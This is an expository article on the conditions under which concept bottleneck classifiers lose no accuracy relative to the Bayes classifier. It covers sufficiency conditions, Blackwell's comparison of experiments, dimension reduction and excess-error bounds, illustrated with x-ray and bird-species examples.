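# When a classifier that predicts through interpretable concepts can match the best possible accuracy

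## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first turns an input, usually an image, into a short list of human-understandable properties, and then predicts the label from that list alone. A doctor or an auditor can inspect the list, whereas an ordinary neural network goes from pixels to label through layers of numbers that are hard to read. But the list holds less information than the image, so relying on it may reduce accuracy. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than a hundred such models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off as one of the two central problems in building them. Under some assumptions, though, the two-step design provably loses no accuracy.

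For example, Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022), in *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, trained a model on chest x-rays, each with 14 yes-or-no disease labels, including atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and lung infiltration (dense material in the lung). The model compresses an image into a few numbers, and a linear rule predicts the diseases from them. People looked at how each number affects the image and named two of them "heart shape" and "lung shape". Lung shape has more weight in predicting infiltration than atelectasis, which makes medical sense. The model's accuracy was 0.903, compared with 0.898 for another model of similar design.

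Comparing two trained models cannot show whether 0.903 is good. Some sick patients and some healthy ones produce x-rays that look the same, so even a perfect reader of x-rays makes mistakes, and nobody knows exactly how many. It is more useful to compare the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from the whole x-ray with the lowest that any classifier could reach from heart shape, lung shape and the other concepts. If the two rates are equal, using only the concepts does not lower the best possible accuracy. The question is when one can prove that they are equal.

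### The error that no classifier can avoid

Write X for the input and Y for the label, which takes one of K values. The *posterior* is the probability of each label given the input:

P(Y = k | X = x)

In words: of all the patients whose x-ray looks exactly like this one, what share have condition k?

A loss function scores a prediction against the truth. *Zero-one loss* is 0 when the predicted label is right and 1 when it is wrong, so its average is the error rate. *Log loss* applies to a model that reports a probability q(k) for every label k. It equals −log q(y), where y is the true label, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Average log loss is lowest when the model reports the posterior.

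The *Bayes classifier* picks the most probable label for each input:

f(x) = the k that maximises P(Y = k | X = x)

No rule has a lower error rate, because at each x this one already makes the bet most likely to win. Its chance of losing the bet is one minus the largest posterior probability. Averaged over all inputs, that gives the *Bayes error*, which Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, write in the standard form:

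B(X) = E[1 − max_k P(Y = k | X)]

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives an example in which zero-one loss and log loss behave differently. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of x-ray, and the probability of disease is 0.55 for one and 0.95 for the other. The Bayes classifier predicts disease for both, so it errs 45% of the time on the first kind and 5% on the second, and the Bayes error is 25%. If the images are then blurred until the two kinds look the same, the probability of disease is 0.75 for every image. The best prediction is still disease, and the error rate is still 25%. But the best achievable log loss rises from about 0.44 to about 0.56 (in natural logarithms), because a forecaster can no longer tell the 0.55 cases from the 0.95 cases. Optimal accuracy therefore guarantees the lowest possible zero-one loss, but not the lowest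 possible log loss.

### Representation, head and bottleneck

A *representation* is whatever the model computes from the input before it predicts, provided that the prediction depends on nothing else:

Z = h(X)

The *head* is the function g that turns the representation into a label, so the whole classifier is

ŷ = g(h(x))

The Bayes error from the representation, B(Z), uses the earlier formula with Z in place of X. It is the error rate of the best possible head, however complicated. The definitions so far don't require Z to be interpretable, so it could be a layer of two thousand unreadable numbers.

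A *concept bottleneck model* is a classifier of this form in which people have decided beforehand what the entries of Z should stand for. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and its modern form, though they trace the idea back to work on faces and animals from 2009. They train on triples (x, c, y): an input, a list of concept values that people have assigned to it, and a label. For knee x-rays the list has ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and the label is a grade of arthritis. The model predicts the concepts and then the grade:

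ĉ = h(x), then ŷ = g(ĉ)

A radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct the bone-spur entry of ĉ and see the grade change.

The two parts can be trained separately, with g fitted to the true concept values, or in sequence, with g fitted to the values that h predicts. They can also be trained jointly, in which case the grade influences what h computes. The head was a small three-layer network for the knees and a single linear layer for a second task, distinguishing 200 bird species. As Knab and colleagues point out, the design implicitly assumes that the input provides no further information about the label once the concepts are known. Choosing ten clinical variables as the concepts does not guarantee that this assumption holds.

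### Why a tie is the best possible result

No representation Z = h(x) can have a lower Bayes error than the input x, because any head g that predicts from Z also gives a classifier of x, g(h(x)), with the same error.

A slower argument locates the loss. Fix a value z of the representation. Many inputs may map to it, and the probability of label k given z is the average of the posteriors of those inputs. The largest entry of an average is never more than the average of the largest entries:

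max_k E[P(Y = k | X) | Z] ≤ E[max_k P(Y = k | X) | Z]

The left side is max_k P(Y = k | Z), the success rate of the best guess from Z. Averaging both sides over Z and subtracting from one gives

B(Z) ≥ B(X)

Suppose two equally common inputs share one value of Z, and their probabilities of disease are 0.9 and 0.2. A classifier that can tell them apart can be right 85% of the time, by predicting disease for the first (right 90% of the time) and no disease for the second (right 80% of the time). A classifier that uses only Z must make the same prediction for both. Their average probability of disease is 0.55, so its best guess is right only 55% of the time. The blurred x-rays above caused no such loss of accuracy because both kinds had the same most probable label.

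The result is old and recurs in unrelated fields. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), which concerns attackers who guess from encrypted traffic which websites people visit, states it in a remark about feature sets. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves it for random processing as well, which matters for models whose encoders add noise.

*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) shows that an invertible transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged, because the original input can be recovered. Taking the absolute value is not invertible. If one class has only negative values and the other only positive values, replacing x with |x| can make the classes overlap. Rimanic and colleagues show that keeping only the positive part of x can raise the Bayes error by as much as a half, as can keeping only the negative part, but keeping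 both parts leaves it unchanged.

A concept model can still beat an ordinary network in an experiment, and Koh and colleagues found that one did slightly better on knee x-rays. The inequality compares the lowest error each kind of model can reach. Trained models have errors above these limits, and a good representation may help a model get closer to its limit with the data it has.

### A representation that loses nothing and explains nothing

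If a tie were all one wanted, it would come for free. Let the representation be the output of the Bayes classifier:

h(x) = the k that maximises P(Y = k | X = x)

The head then copies Z to the output. Rimanic and colleagues use this map to show that an input can be reduced to as few values as there are labels without raising the Bayes error. Although the head is as simple as possible, the explanation is useless to the doctor, because the "concept" behind a prediction of atelectasis is a box labeled "atelectasis". Setting Z to the whole posterior also preserves the best possible log loss, but it is no better as an explanation.

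The trick also appears in work on real models. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) studies classifiers that supplement their concepts with an extra channel of unlabelled numbers. It describes a model in which one neuron of that channel encodes the label and a linear layer reads it off. The linear layer is easy to follow and shows that the prediction came from the neuron, but it doesn't show what went into the neuron.

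A cruder version can arise in models that get their concepts from a language model. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to list the features by which one recognises each class. They then deleted every concept whose text embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to that of a class name, because a bottleneck containing the classes "would defeat the purpose of an explanation". This filter is sensible, but it checks only names, so it cannot catch a concept with an innocuous name whose numerical score encodes the label.

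So a theorem of the form "this classifier passes everything through a representation and is still optimal" is informative only if the representation must also satisfy some condition besides accuracy.

### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers do not agree on what interpretability requires. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complain that the field has never settled on a formal definition, and Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make much the same complaint about concepts in particular. In practice, four requirements recur, often two or three at once.

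The concept bottleneck model requires **concepts that people have named and labelled**. We can measure part of this requirement by checking, on new data, how often the model's predictions of bone spurs agree with the radiologists' labels. Oikarinen and colleagues loosen the requirement by using a language model to name the concepts and a second model, trained to match images with text, to replace the human labellers.

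**Concepts that match the factors behind the data.** Here we assume that hidden causes produced the x-ray, some related to the disease (the shape of the lung) and some not (the make of the scanner). A representation qualifies if its entries equal the disease-related causes, except possibly in order and scale. This requirement, which Taeb and colleagues impose, is the most demanding of the four because nobody observes the hidden causes. Marconato and colleagues also want the representation to match the vocabulary of the person who will read the explanation. For example, a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which a patient will find meaningless.

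A person can name some concepts by recognising them in pictures, which is how "heart shape" and "lung shape" got their names. The model of Taeb and colleagues is a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image to a few numbers and another rebuilds an image from them. One changes a single number, holds the rest fixed and looks at how the rebuilt image changes. An expert can name the number if only the outline of the heart moves, but naming gets hard if the heart and lungs move together, as they did with the rival model.

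A linear layer qualifies as a **simple head** and is by far the most common choice in the survey by Knab and colleagues. Short logical rules and small decision trees would also qualify. Oikarinen and colleagues tune their linear layer until each class depends on only 25 to 35 concepts. Debot and Marra call the simplicity of the head functional interpretability and distinguish it from representation interpretability, which concerns the head's inputs. The distinction is useful because a model can have either property without the other. The label-valued representation has the simplest possible head, while a model with perfectly readable concepts may combine them through an opaque network.

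Two of these are mathematical statements that can be used directly in a proof, namely that the entries equal the hidden causes up to order and scale, and that the head is linear. Agreement with human labels can also be used once somebody fixes the labels. Recognition can only be assumed. Taeb and colleagues state this assumption openly, calling their model interpretable where it is reasonable to suppose that an expert can understand the true factors. If nobody can make sense of the factors, the guarantee of accuracy still holds, but the model no longer provides an explanation.

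Barbiero and colleagues try to define interpretability mathematically in terms of the user. They call a function interpretable to a user if the user, given a translation of the same inputs, reaches the same results. Checking this for every input is impractical, since a hundred black-or-white pixels already allow about 10^30 images, so they assume a small set of concepts that keeps nearly all of the input's information about the label. But an accuracy guarantee has to establish that the concepts keep this information, so a definition that assumes it cannot help to prove it. Concepts can also keep the information without being intelligible. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a score for how well a set of concepts recovers a model's predictions, and warns that concepts that make no sense to people can still score very high.

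Whether people understand and use the concepts has to be tested by experiment. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 participants, using models with six concepts each. In one, people sorted photographs of two sparrow species by visible features such as a striped chest. They got 73% right unaided and 79% when they saw the model's answer, a difference that could be chance. When they were shown the concepts, they got 82%, a clear improvement over no help. In the other experiment, people sorted emails into honest and fraudulent using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", and overall, showing the concepts gave no detectable improvement over showing only the model's answer. When people could correct the concepts, about a third never did. The benefit to people differed between the two experiments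 even though the models had similar formal properties, including concepts with human names and a linear head.

### Where accuracy can go missing

A trained concept model can fall short of the Bayes classifier in three places. With "allowed" meaning whatever counts as a simple head, the shortfall splits exactly:

error of the trained model − B(X)
= [B(Z) − B(X)]
+ [lowest error of any allowed head on Z − B(Z)]
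+ [error of the trained model − lowest error of any allowed head on Z]

The first bracket is the *excess Bayes error*, the part due to the representation, which no head can remove. The second is the extra error from using a simple head when the best rule from Z is complicated. The third arises because training on finite data rarely finds even the best simple head. Rimanic and colleagues use a two-part version for classifiers that copy the majority label among the nearest training examples, with one part for the transformation of the input and one for the limited sample. No bracket can be negative, so a proof of optimal accuracy has to bring all three to zero. The theorem of Taeb and colleagues does this using assumptions about how the images arise, which heads suffice and how much data there is.

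## What a representation must keep for accuracy to survive

A better head or more data can reduce the other two parts of the shortfall, but only a different representation can reduce the excess Bayes error, B(Z) − B(X). This excess can be zero even when the representation leaves out something useful. Suppose an x-ray can show sign A, sign B, both or neither, that these four cases are equally common, and that nothing else in the image is related to the disease.

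| Sign A | Sign B | Probability of disease | Best prediction | Its error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.95 | disease | 5% |
| present | absent | 0.55 | disease | 45% |
| absent | present | 0.30 | no disease | 30% |
| absent | absent | 0.10 | no disease | 10% |

The Bayes error is the average of the last column, 22.5%. If B is hidden, the probability of disease is 0.75 among patients with sign A (the average of 0.95 and 0.55) and 0.20 among the rest. The best prediction is disease for the first group and no disease for the second, with error rates of 25% and 20%, so the overall error is still 22.5%. If A is hidden instead, the two probabilities are 0.625 and 0.325, and the lowest possible error rises to 35%.

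B is informative because it raises the probability of disease whether or not A is present. But once A is known, B never changes which prediction is best.

### The exact condition

A representation is *sufficient for accuracy* if some head can carry out a Bayes classifier from it. Sevetlidis proves that, under any loss, a representation allows optimal prediction exactly when at least one optimal rule is a function of it. For zero-one loss:

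B(Z) = B(X) if and only if some Bayes classifier has the form f(x) = g(h(x))

The proof is short. Take any head g. At input x its prediction is right with probability P(Y = g(h(x)) | X = x), while a Bayes classifier is right with the largest posterior probability. Averaging the difference gives

error of g(h(X)) − B(X) = E[max_k P(Y = k | X) − P(Y = g(h(X)) | X)]

The quantity in square brackets is never negative, so its average is zero only if it is zero at every input outside a set of total probability zero. If B(Z) = B(X), the best head on Z makes the left side zero, so it picks a most probable label at every input outside such a set and is therefore a Bayes classifier. Conversely, if a Bayes classifier has the form g(h(x)), then the head g has error B(X), and no head can do better, so B(Z) = B(X).

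A loss at one kind of input therefore cannot be offset by a gain at another. How common each kind of input is doesn't matter either. In the example, A stays sufficient for accuracy even if some of the four combinations become more common than others, as long as the four probabilities of disease stay the same.

### Grouping inputs by their best prediction

Suppose for now that every input has a single most probable label. Two inputs belong to the same group when they share that label. Sevetlidis calls this grouping the *Bayes quotient*. In the example it has two groups, x-rays with sign A and x-rays without it. A representation is sufficient for accuracy exactly when inputs from different groups never share a value of Z. B fails this test because "B present" includes both an input with probability 0.95 and one with probability 0.30.

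Splitting a group does not lower the best achievable accuracy, so the pair (A, B) is also sufficient, as is any longer list that includes A. A sufficient representation is *minimal* if it splits no group, which means that it holds the optimal decision and nothing else. Here, both A and the output of the Bayes classifier, which explained nothing in the previous section, are minimal. They are the same function on these inputs, because sign A is present exactly when disease is the best prediction. The theory of sufficiency therefore gives no way to distinguish a sign that a radiologist can point to from a box labelled "disease".

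Training a network for accuracy does not by itself produce a minimal representation. Sevetlidis trained networks to identify the biological family of living things in photographs, which covered 277 species from 40 families. He then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from its representation. The classifier was right 43% of the time with a representation of 512 numbers and 32% with 64 numbers, compared with less than 1% for guessing. The smaller representation was no worse for recognising families. Much of the extra information about species was probably there before this training, because the networks had been pretrained on general photographs, and a linear classifier could already identify the species 46% of the time from the pretrained representation. A linear classifier can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, so these figures may understate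 how much species information the representations contain.

Surplus information slightly worsens predictions when data are limited. In a simulation, Sevetlidis added an irrelevant seven-valued variable to a representation with ten possible values. The best possible log loss stayed at 0.504, but a head trained on 10,000 examples had to estimate 70 probabilities instead of ten, and its log loss rose from 0.504 to 0.507.

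### Ties

If two labels tie for the highest probability at some input, there is more than one Bayes classifier, and the condition is looser. Each value of Z then needs only one label that is optimal for essentially all inputs with that value, even if those inputs differ in which other labels are also optimal. With two labels, for example, an x-ray with a disease probability of exactly 0.5 can share a value of Z with any other x-ray, because either prediction is optimal for it.

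With three labels, checking inputs two at a time is not enough. Take three equally common inputs with these posteriors:

(1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 0, 1/2)

Any two of the three inputs share an optimal label, so a representation can merge any two without losing accuracy. If it merges all three, every label has probability 1/3, and the error rises from 1/2 to 2/3. There is no single coarsest grouping, since the three possible pairwise mergers are equally good. For this reason, Sevetlidis defines the Bayes quotient and minimality only where the best decision is unique.

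### What other losses require

The same argument works for any loss, with "most probable label" replaced by whatever report has the lowest expected loss. Sevetlidis derives the requirement for the usual ones:

| Loss | What the representation must determine |
|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | the most probable label |
| Squared loss, for a numerical label | the average label given the input |
| Brier loss (squared error of a forecast probability, two labels) | P(Y = 1 given the input) |
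| Log loss | the whole posterior |
| Any strictly proper scoring rule | the whole distribution of the label given the input |

A strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss or Brier loss, is a loss for forecasts whose average is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. In the four-input example, every row except the first requires the representation to keep all four inputs distinct.

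The rows are not ordered from weak to strong. A representation that is optimal for predicting a numerical score may still reduce accuracy in predicting the category. Suppose the label is a severity grade of 0, 1 or 2. One patient certainly has grade 1, and another is equally likely to have grade 0 or grade 2. The average grade is 1 for both, so a representation can merge them and still be optimal under squared loss. But no single grade is the best guess for both, so merging them reduces accuracy.

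What a representation must keep also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed disease has a loss of 3. If the probability of disease is p, predicting disease has expected loss 1 − p and predicting no disease has expected loss 3p, so it is better to predict disease whenever p is above 0.25. The third kind of x-ray, with p = 0.30, should now get the same prediction as the first two, and A no longer separates the x-rays that call for different predictions. The average loss per patient is 0.375 when the classifier uses both signs and 0.425 when it uses A alone.

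More generally, suppose a false alarm has loss c and a miss has loss 1 − c, so that predicting disease is best when p is above c. A is sufficient if c lies between 0.30 and 0.55. It is also sufficient if c is below 0.10 or above 0.95, because the best prediction is then the same for everyone. For other values of c, A is not sufficient.

Log loss combines all these thresholds. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, Reid and Williamson (2009) use the fact that every proper scoring rule for two labels is a weighted sum of such cost-weighted errors. For log loss the weight at threshold c is 1/(c(1 − c)). Suppose a forecaster gives probability q to a patient who turns out to have the disease. At every threshold above q the forecast leads to a miss, which costs 1 − c. Multiplying by the weight leaves 1/c, and summing over the thresholds from q to 1 gives

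∫ dc/c (from q to 1) = −log q

which is the log loss. Every threshold has positive weight, so a representation has to be sufficient at practically all of them to reach the best possible log loss. A fails between 0.10 and 0.30 and between 0.55 and 0.95.

### Keeping enough for every loss

A stronger condition protects against all losses at once. A representation is *sufficient for the label* if

P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X)

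for essentially every input. Once the representation is known, the input then provides no further information about the label. A fails this condition, because it gives a probability of 0.75 where the input gives 0.95 or 0.55.

The *conditional mutual information* I(Y; X | Z) is the lowest average log loss from Z minus the lowest from X, and it equals zero exactly when Z is sufficient for the label. With base-2 logarithms, the lowest log loss is 0.7666 bits from A and 0.6574 bits from both signs, so using A alone loses 0.109 bits. This is nearly a third of the 0.341 bits that the two signs together provide about the disease, but losing it has no effect on accuracy.

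Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, call a transformation of the input *universally lossless* if it leaves the lowest expected loss unchanged for every loss function. They prove that a transformation is universally lossless if and only if it is sufficient for the label. They suspect that this result was already known but could not find it stated in this form, and they credit the two-label case to Devroye and colleagues.

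If Z gives the same posterior as X, then every decision has the same expected loss given Z as given X, so the best decision is also the same.

For the other direction, suppose the posteriors differ. Then some label k has different probabilities at inputs that share a value of Z, and we can choose a number c between those probabilities. Let the task be to predict whether the label is k, with a loss of c for a wrong yes and 1 − c for a wrong no. The best prediction is yes at some of these inputs and no at others. A head that takes only Z as input must give the same output for all of them, so under this loss it does worse than a rule that uses the full input.

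Györfi and colleagues consider cases where one party collects and compresses the data and another makes the predictions later or elsewhere. A concept model can be in the same position. If a hospital fixes its list of concepts before anyone has decided how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, concepts that are sufficient for accuracy may not be sufficient for the costs chosen later, as the 3-to-1 costs above showed. Concepts that are sufficient for the label are sufficient for any costs. Checking log loss is enough to establish this, because a representation that reaches the best possible log loss must determine the whole posterior. Györfi and colleagues also give a statistical test of the condition and bounds for representations that nearly meet it, which the next section covers.

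### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of information across all losses, a method Blackwell credited to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. It defines an experiment as a set of probability distributions, one for each possible state of the world. Performing the experiment means observing one draw from the distribution for the true state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second are also attainable with the first. In classification, the state is the label, so looking at the x-ray is one experiment and looking at the concepts is another.

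Blackwell showed that one can replace an observation with its likelihoods under each state, scaled to add up to one, and lose nothing in any decision problem. If the states are equally likely beforehand, these scaled likelihoods are the posterior probabilities of the states.

Blackwell also defined one experiment as *sufficient* for another if its result, plus some randomness that does not depend on the state, is enough to simulate the other experiment. He proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, but in 1951 he could prove the converse only for two states. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* sets out the general theorem, that the two relations are the same for any finite number of states.

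One can always compute the concepts from the x-ray, so the x-ray is at least as informative about the diagnosis. Suppose someone who knows only the concept values, and not the diagnosis, generates artificial x-rays at random to match them. The concepts are sufficient for the label, meaning they are as informative about it as the x-ray, exactly when some way of doing this produces x-rays that are as useful for diagnosis as real ones. A alone is not sufficient, because a patient whose real x-ray shows both signs has a 95% chance of disease, but no artificial x-ray generated from A alone can indicate a chance above 75%.

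QuantEcon gives another equivalent test, in which the more informative of two experiments spreads the updated probabilities further around the same average. The doctor in the example initially puts the chance of disease at 47.5%. Checking sign A moves this to 75% or 20%, and checking sign B moves it to 62.5% or 32.5%, with equal probability in each case. A is therefore better than B under every loss. Many pairs of representations cannot be ranked this way, because each is better under some losses.

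Blackwell's comparison does not depend on how common the states are, provided each has some chance of occurring. Sufficiency for the label therefore still holds if the disease becomes more or less common, as long as sick patients and healthy patients each look the same as before, but sufficiency for accuracy may be lost. Suppose a second hospital has half as many sick patients for each healthy one, so that 31% of its patients have the disease instead of 47.5%. For patients with A but not B, the probability of disease falls from 0.55 to 0.38, and the best prediction changes to no disease. The lowest error rate is now 17.2% with both signs and 23.0% with A alone, whereas the two rates were equal at the first hospital.

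### Representations made of weighted sums

Statisticians have studied both conditions for a restricted kind of representation, under the name *sufficient dimension reduction*. The input is a list of numbers, and each entry of Z is a weighted sum of them:

Z = WᵀX

where each column of W holds the weights of one sum. Only the subspace spanned by the columns matters, since any other set of columns spanning it gives the same information.

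*The Maximum Separation Subspace in Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Categorical Response* (Zhang, Mai and Zou, 2020) gives the two main definitions. The *central subspace* is the intersection of all subspaces that are sufficient for the label, provided that the intersection is itself sufficient. It is then the smallest subspace that keeps the whole posterior. The *central discriminant subspace* is defined the same way, with "sufficient for accuracy" in place of "sufficient for the label", so it keeps only the decision. It comes from Cook and Yin's *Dimension reduction and visualization in discriminant analysis (with discussion)* (2001). When both exist, the central subspace contains the central discriminant subspace.

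The central discriminant subspace can have dimension zero even when the central subspace does not. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the input is a pair of independent, normally distributed numbers. The label is always 1 when the first number is positive, and is 1 with probability 0.6 when it is negative. Always predicting 1 gives the lowest possible error rate, 20%, so the central discriminant subspace has dimension zero. The central subspace still contains the first number, because its sign determines whether the label is certain to be 1 or has only a 60% chance of being 1. Similarly, if no x-ray makes a rare disease more likely than not, a classifier can achieve optimal accuracy by always predicting that the disease is absent. In such cases an empty list of concepts is sufficient for optimal accuracy, so a proof that a longer list achieves it has little value.

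In one standard model the two subspaces coincide. If the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, and the classes differ in their means μ_k but share a covariance matrix Σ, then both subspaces are the span of the vectors

Σ⁻¹(μ_k − μ_1), for k = 2, …, K

as Boonstra, Kim and Young (2025) state in *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction*. With two classes the reason is easy to see. The posterior depends on a single weighted sum, and as this sum increases the probability of one class climbs all the way from near 0 to near 1. It must cross one half on the way, so the direction that changes the posterior also changes the decision.

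Boonstra and colleagues state the same equality for classes with different covariances, but that version is too strong. Suppose nine tenths of the inputs come from one class, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 2, and the rest come from a second class, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 1. The larger class is the better guess everywhere, so the best decision can be made without the input. But computing the posterior requires the input, because the probability of the smaller class falls from 18% at zero to almost nothing far away.

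This distinction affects how many dimensions to keep. In *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose adding dimensions until predictions on new data stop improving. They prove that the number of dimensions at which the best possible loss stops improving depends on which loss is used. It is the dimension of the central subspace for log loss, but only that of the central discriminant subspace for zero-one loss. Likewise, a designer who adds concepts to a model until its accuracy stops improving may stop too early for a user who needs probabilities. In the four-input example, accuracy stops improving after A, but adding B still improves log loss.

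A smallest sufficient subspace, called the central subspace, does not always exist. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, two numbers always have the same sign, and the label is that sign. Either number alone predicts the label perfectly, but the subspaces for the two share only the zero vector, which carries no information about the label. Two lists of concepts can also both be sufficient without sharing a concept, so sufficiency alone cannot show that a list contains the right ones. The central subspace exists whenever the possible inputs fill a convex region, which is one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

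The four x-rays at the start of this section do not fill such a region. If "present" is 1 and "absent" is 0, the weighted sum 2A + B equals 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four inputs, so one number is enough to recover both signs. The number of entries in a representation is therefore a poor measure of how much information it holds, unless each entry can take only a few values.

### The smallest possible number of concepts

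When every concept is a plain yes or no, the Bayes quotient gives a lower limit on the length of the list. Suppose that each of K labels is the only best prediction for some inputs that actually occur. Inputs with different best labels cannot share a value of Z, so Z must take at least K values. A list of m binary concepts has at most 2^m combinations, which means that

2^m ≥ K, or m ≥ log₂ K

For 200 bird species, log₂ 200 is about 7.6, so the list needs at least eight binary concepts. Seven would give only 128 combinations, so at least 72 species would never be predicted, whatever head was used. If the species were equally common and every photograph clearly showed its species, the best accuracy with seven concepts would be 64%, compared with 100% from the photographs. Fewer concepts are needed if each can take more values. For example, five concepts with three values each would be enough,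 since they have 243 combinations. Species that are never the best guess, for example because a more common bird looks just like them, do not count towards K.

Matching the best possible accuracy is easy if the concepts can be meaningless. One can number the 200 bird species from 0 to 199 in binary and use each of the eight digits as a yes-or-no concept. These concepts lose no accuracy, but each one picks out an arbitrary group of about a hundred species or fewer. A list of features that people can see will usually have to be much longer.

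The number of binary concepts needed for sufficiency for the label depends on how many different posteriors there are. The four x-rays have four different posteriors, so the minimum is two concepts. In general, m binary concepts can produce at most 2^m different probabilities. If the probability of disease varies continuously, as it may in real images, no finite list of binary concepts is sufficient for the label, but a single concept, whether the disease is more likely than not, is still sufficient for accuracy.

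## How much accuracy is lost when the condition nearly holds

A list of concepts chosen by people will rarely be enough to match the best possible accuracy exactly. The loss depends on how many decisions change when a classifier uses only the concepts, and on how clear-cut those decisions were.

Suppose there are two labels, and write η(x) for P(Y = 1 | X = x). At each input, compare the best decision from Z with the best decision from X. If they agree, Z costs nothing there. If they differ, the decision from X is right with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is larger, and the decision from Z is right with the smaller probability. The gap is |2η(x) − 1|, so

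B(Z) − B(X) = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{the two decisions differ} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use the same formula for the excess error of any trained classifier, and *Minimax convergence rates of a binary plug-in type classification procedure* (2026) starts from it in a proof about classifying random paths.

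In the four-input example, a classifier that uses only sign B differs from the best possible classifier on two groups of patients. It predicts no disease for patients with A alone, whose probability of disease is 0.55, which lowers accuracy in that group by 10 percentage points. It predicts disease for patients with B alone, whose probability is 0.30, which lowers accuracy in that group by 40 points. Each group is a quarter of the patients, so the total loss is (10 + 40)/4 = 12.5 points, which matches the rise in error rate from 22.5% to 35%. A classifier that uses only A makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier, so it loses no accuracy.

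### Why near-ties are cheap

Suppose that using Z in place of X never moves the probability of disease by more than t. A decision can then flip only where η(x) lies within t of one half, and each flip costs at most 2t. Therefore

B(Z) − B(X) ≤ 2t · P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t)

The loss is small twice over, because each flip is cheap and few inputs may be close enough to flip. Audibert and Tsybakov limit the number of such inputs with a *margin assumption*:

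P(0 < |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0

A larger α means fewer near-ties. Under this assumption, the loss is at most 2C·t^(1+α). For example, if η(X) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the assumption holds with C = 2 and α = 1, and the loss is at most 4t². Errors of up to 5 percentage points in the probability of disease then reduce accuracy by at most one percentage point. If no input has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, errors smaller than 10 percentage points don't reduce accuracy.

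### From lost information to lost accuracy

The exact formula requires knowing which decisions flip. A cruder bound requires knowing only how much information Z loses, and it works for any number of labels. The proof by Rimanic and colleagues uses the distance between the two posteriors.

Let k* be the best label given the full input x, and let z = h(x). The best guess from z is right with probability max_k P(Y = k | z), which is at least P(Y = k* | z). Hence

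B(Z) − B(X) ≤ E[P(Y = k* | X) − P(Y = k* | Z)]

The difference in the probability of one label is at most the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all labels:

TV(x) = ½ Σ_k |P(Y = k | x) − P(Y = k | z)|

With two labels, the distance between P(Y | X) and P(Y | Z) is the absolute difference between the probability of disease given X and the probability given Z. The excess Bayes error is at most the mean of this distance.

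*Pinsker's inequality* turns this distance into information. It states that TV ≤ √(D/2), where D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, here the extra log loss from forecasting with P(Y | z) when the true probabilities are P(Y | x):

D(x) = Σ_k P(Y = k | x) · ln[P(Y = k | x) / P(Y = k | z)]

The average of D over all inputs is I(Y; X | Z), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. (One bit is about 0.693 nats.) Since an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average,

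B(Z) − B(X) ≤ E[TV(X)] ≤ √(I(Y; X | Z)/2)

For the four x-rays, in percentage points:

| Representation | Exact loss | Mean-distance bound | Information lost | Information bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign A | 0 | 15.0 | 0.076 nats | 19.5 |
| sign B | 12.5 | 27.5 | 0.190 nats | 30.9 |

Both bounds for B are too large to be useful. A classifier that ignores the x-ray and always predicts no disease is wrong 47.5% of the time. That is 25 percentage points above the Bayes error, and both bounds are larger than that.

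For A, the slack arises because the total variation distance uses absolute values, so gains are added to the loss instead of offsetting it. Hiding sign B lowers the estimated probability of disease from 0.95 to 0.75 for one group and raises it from 0.55 to 0.75 for another. The best guess is disease for both groups, so its estimated success rate falls by 20 points in one and rises by 20 in the other, and the average does not change.

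If a representation loses no information, the bound is zero and no accuracy is lost, but sign A shows that accuracy can also be preserved when some information is lost. In Sevetlidis's simulation from the previous section, a representation that kept only the best label raised the lowest possible log loss from 0.504 to 0.562. The information bound would allow a loss of up to 17 percentage points of accuracy, but the true loss was zero. Sevetlidis leaves a theory of approximately sufficient representations to future work.

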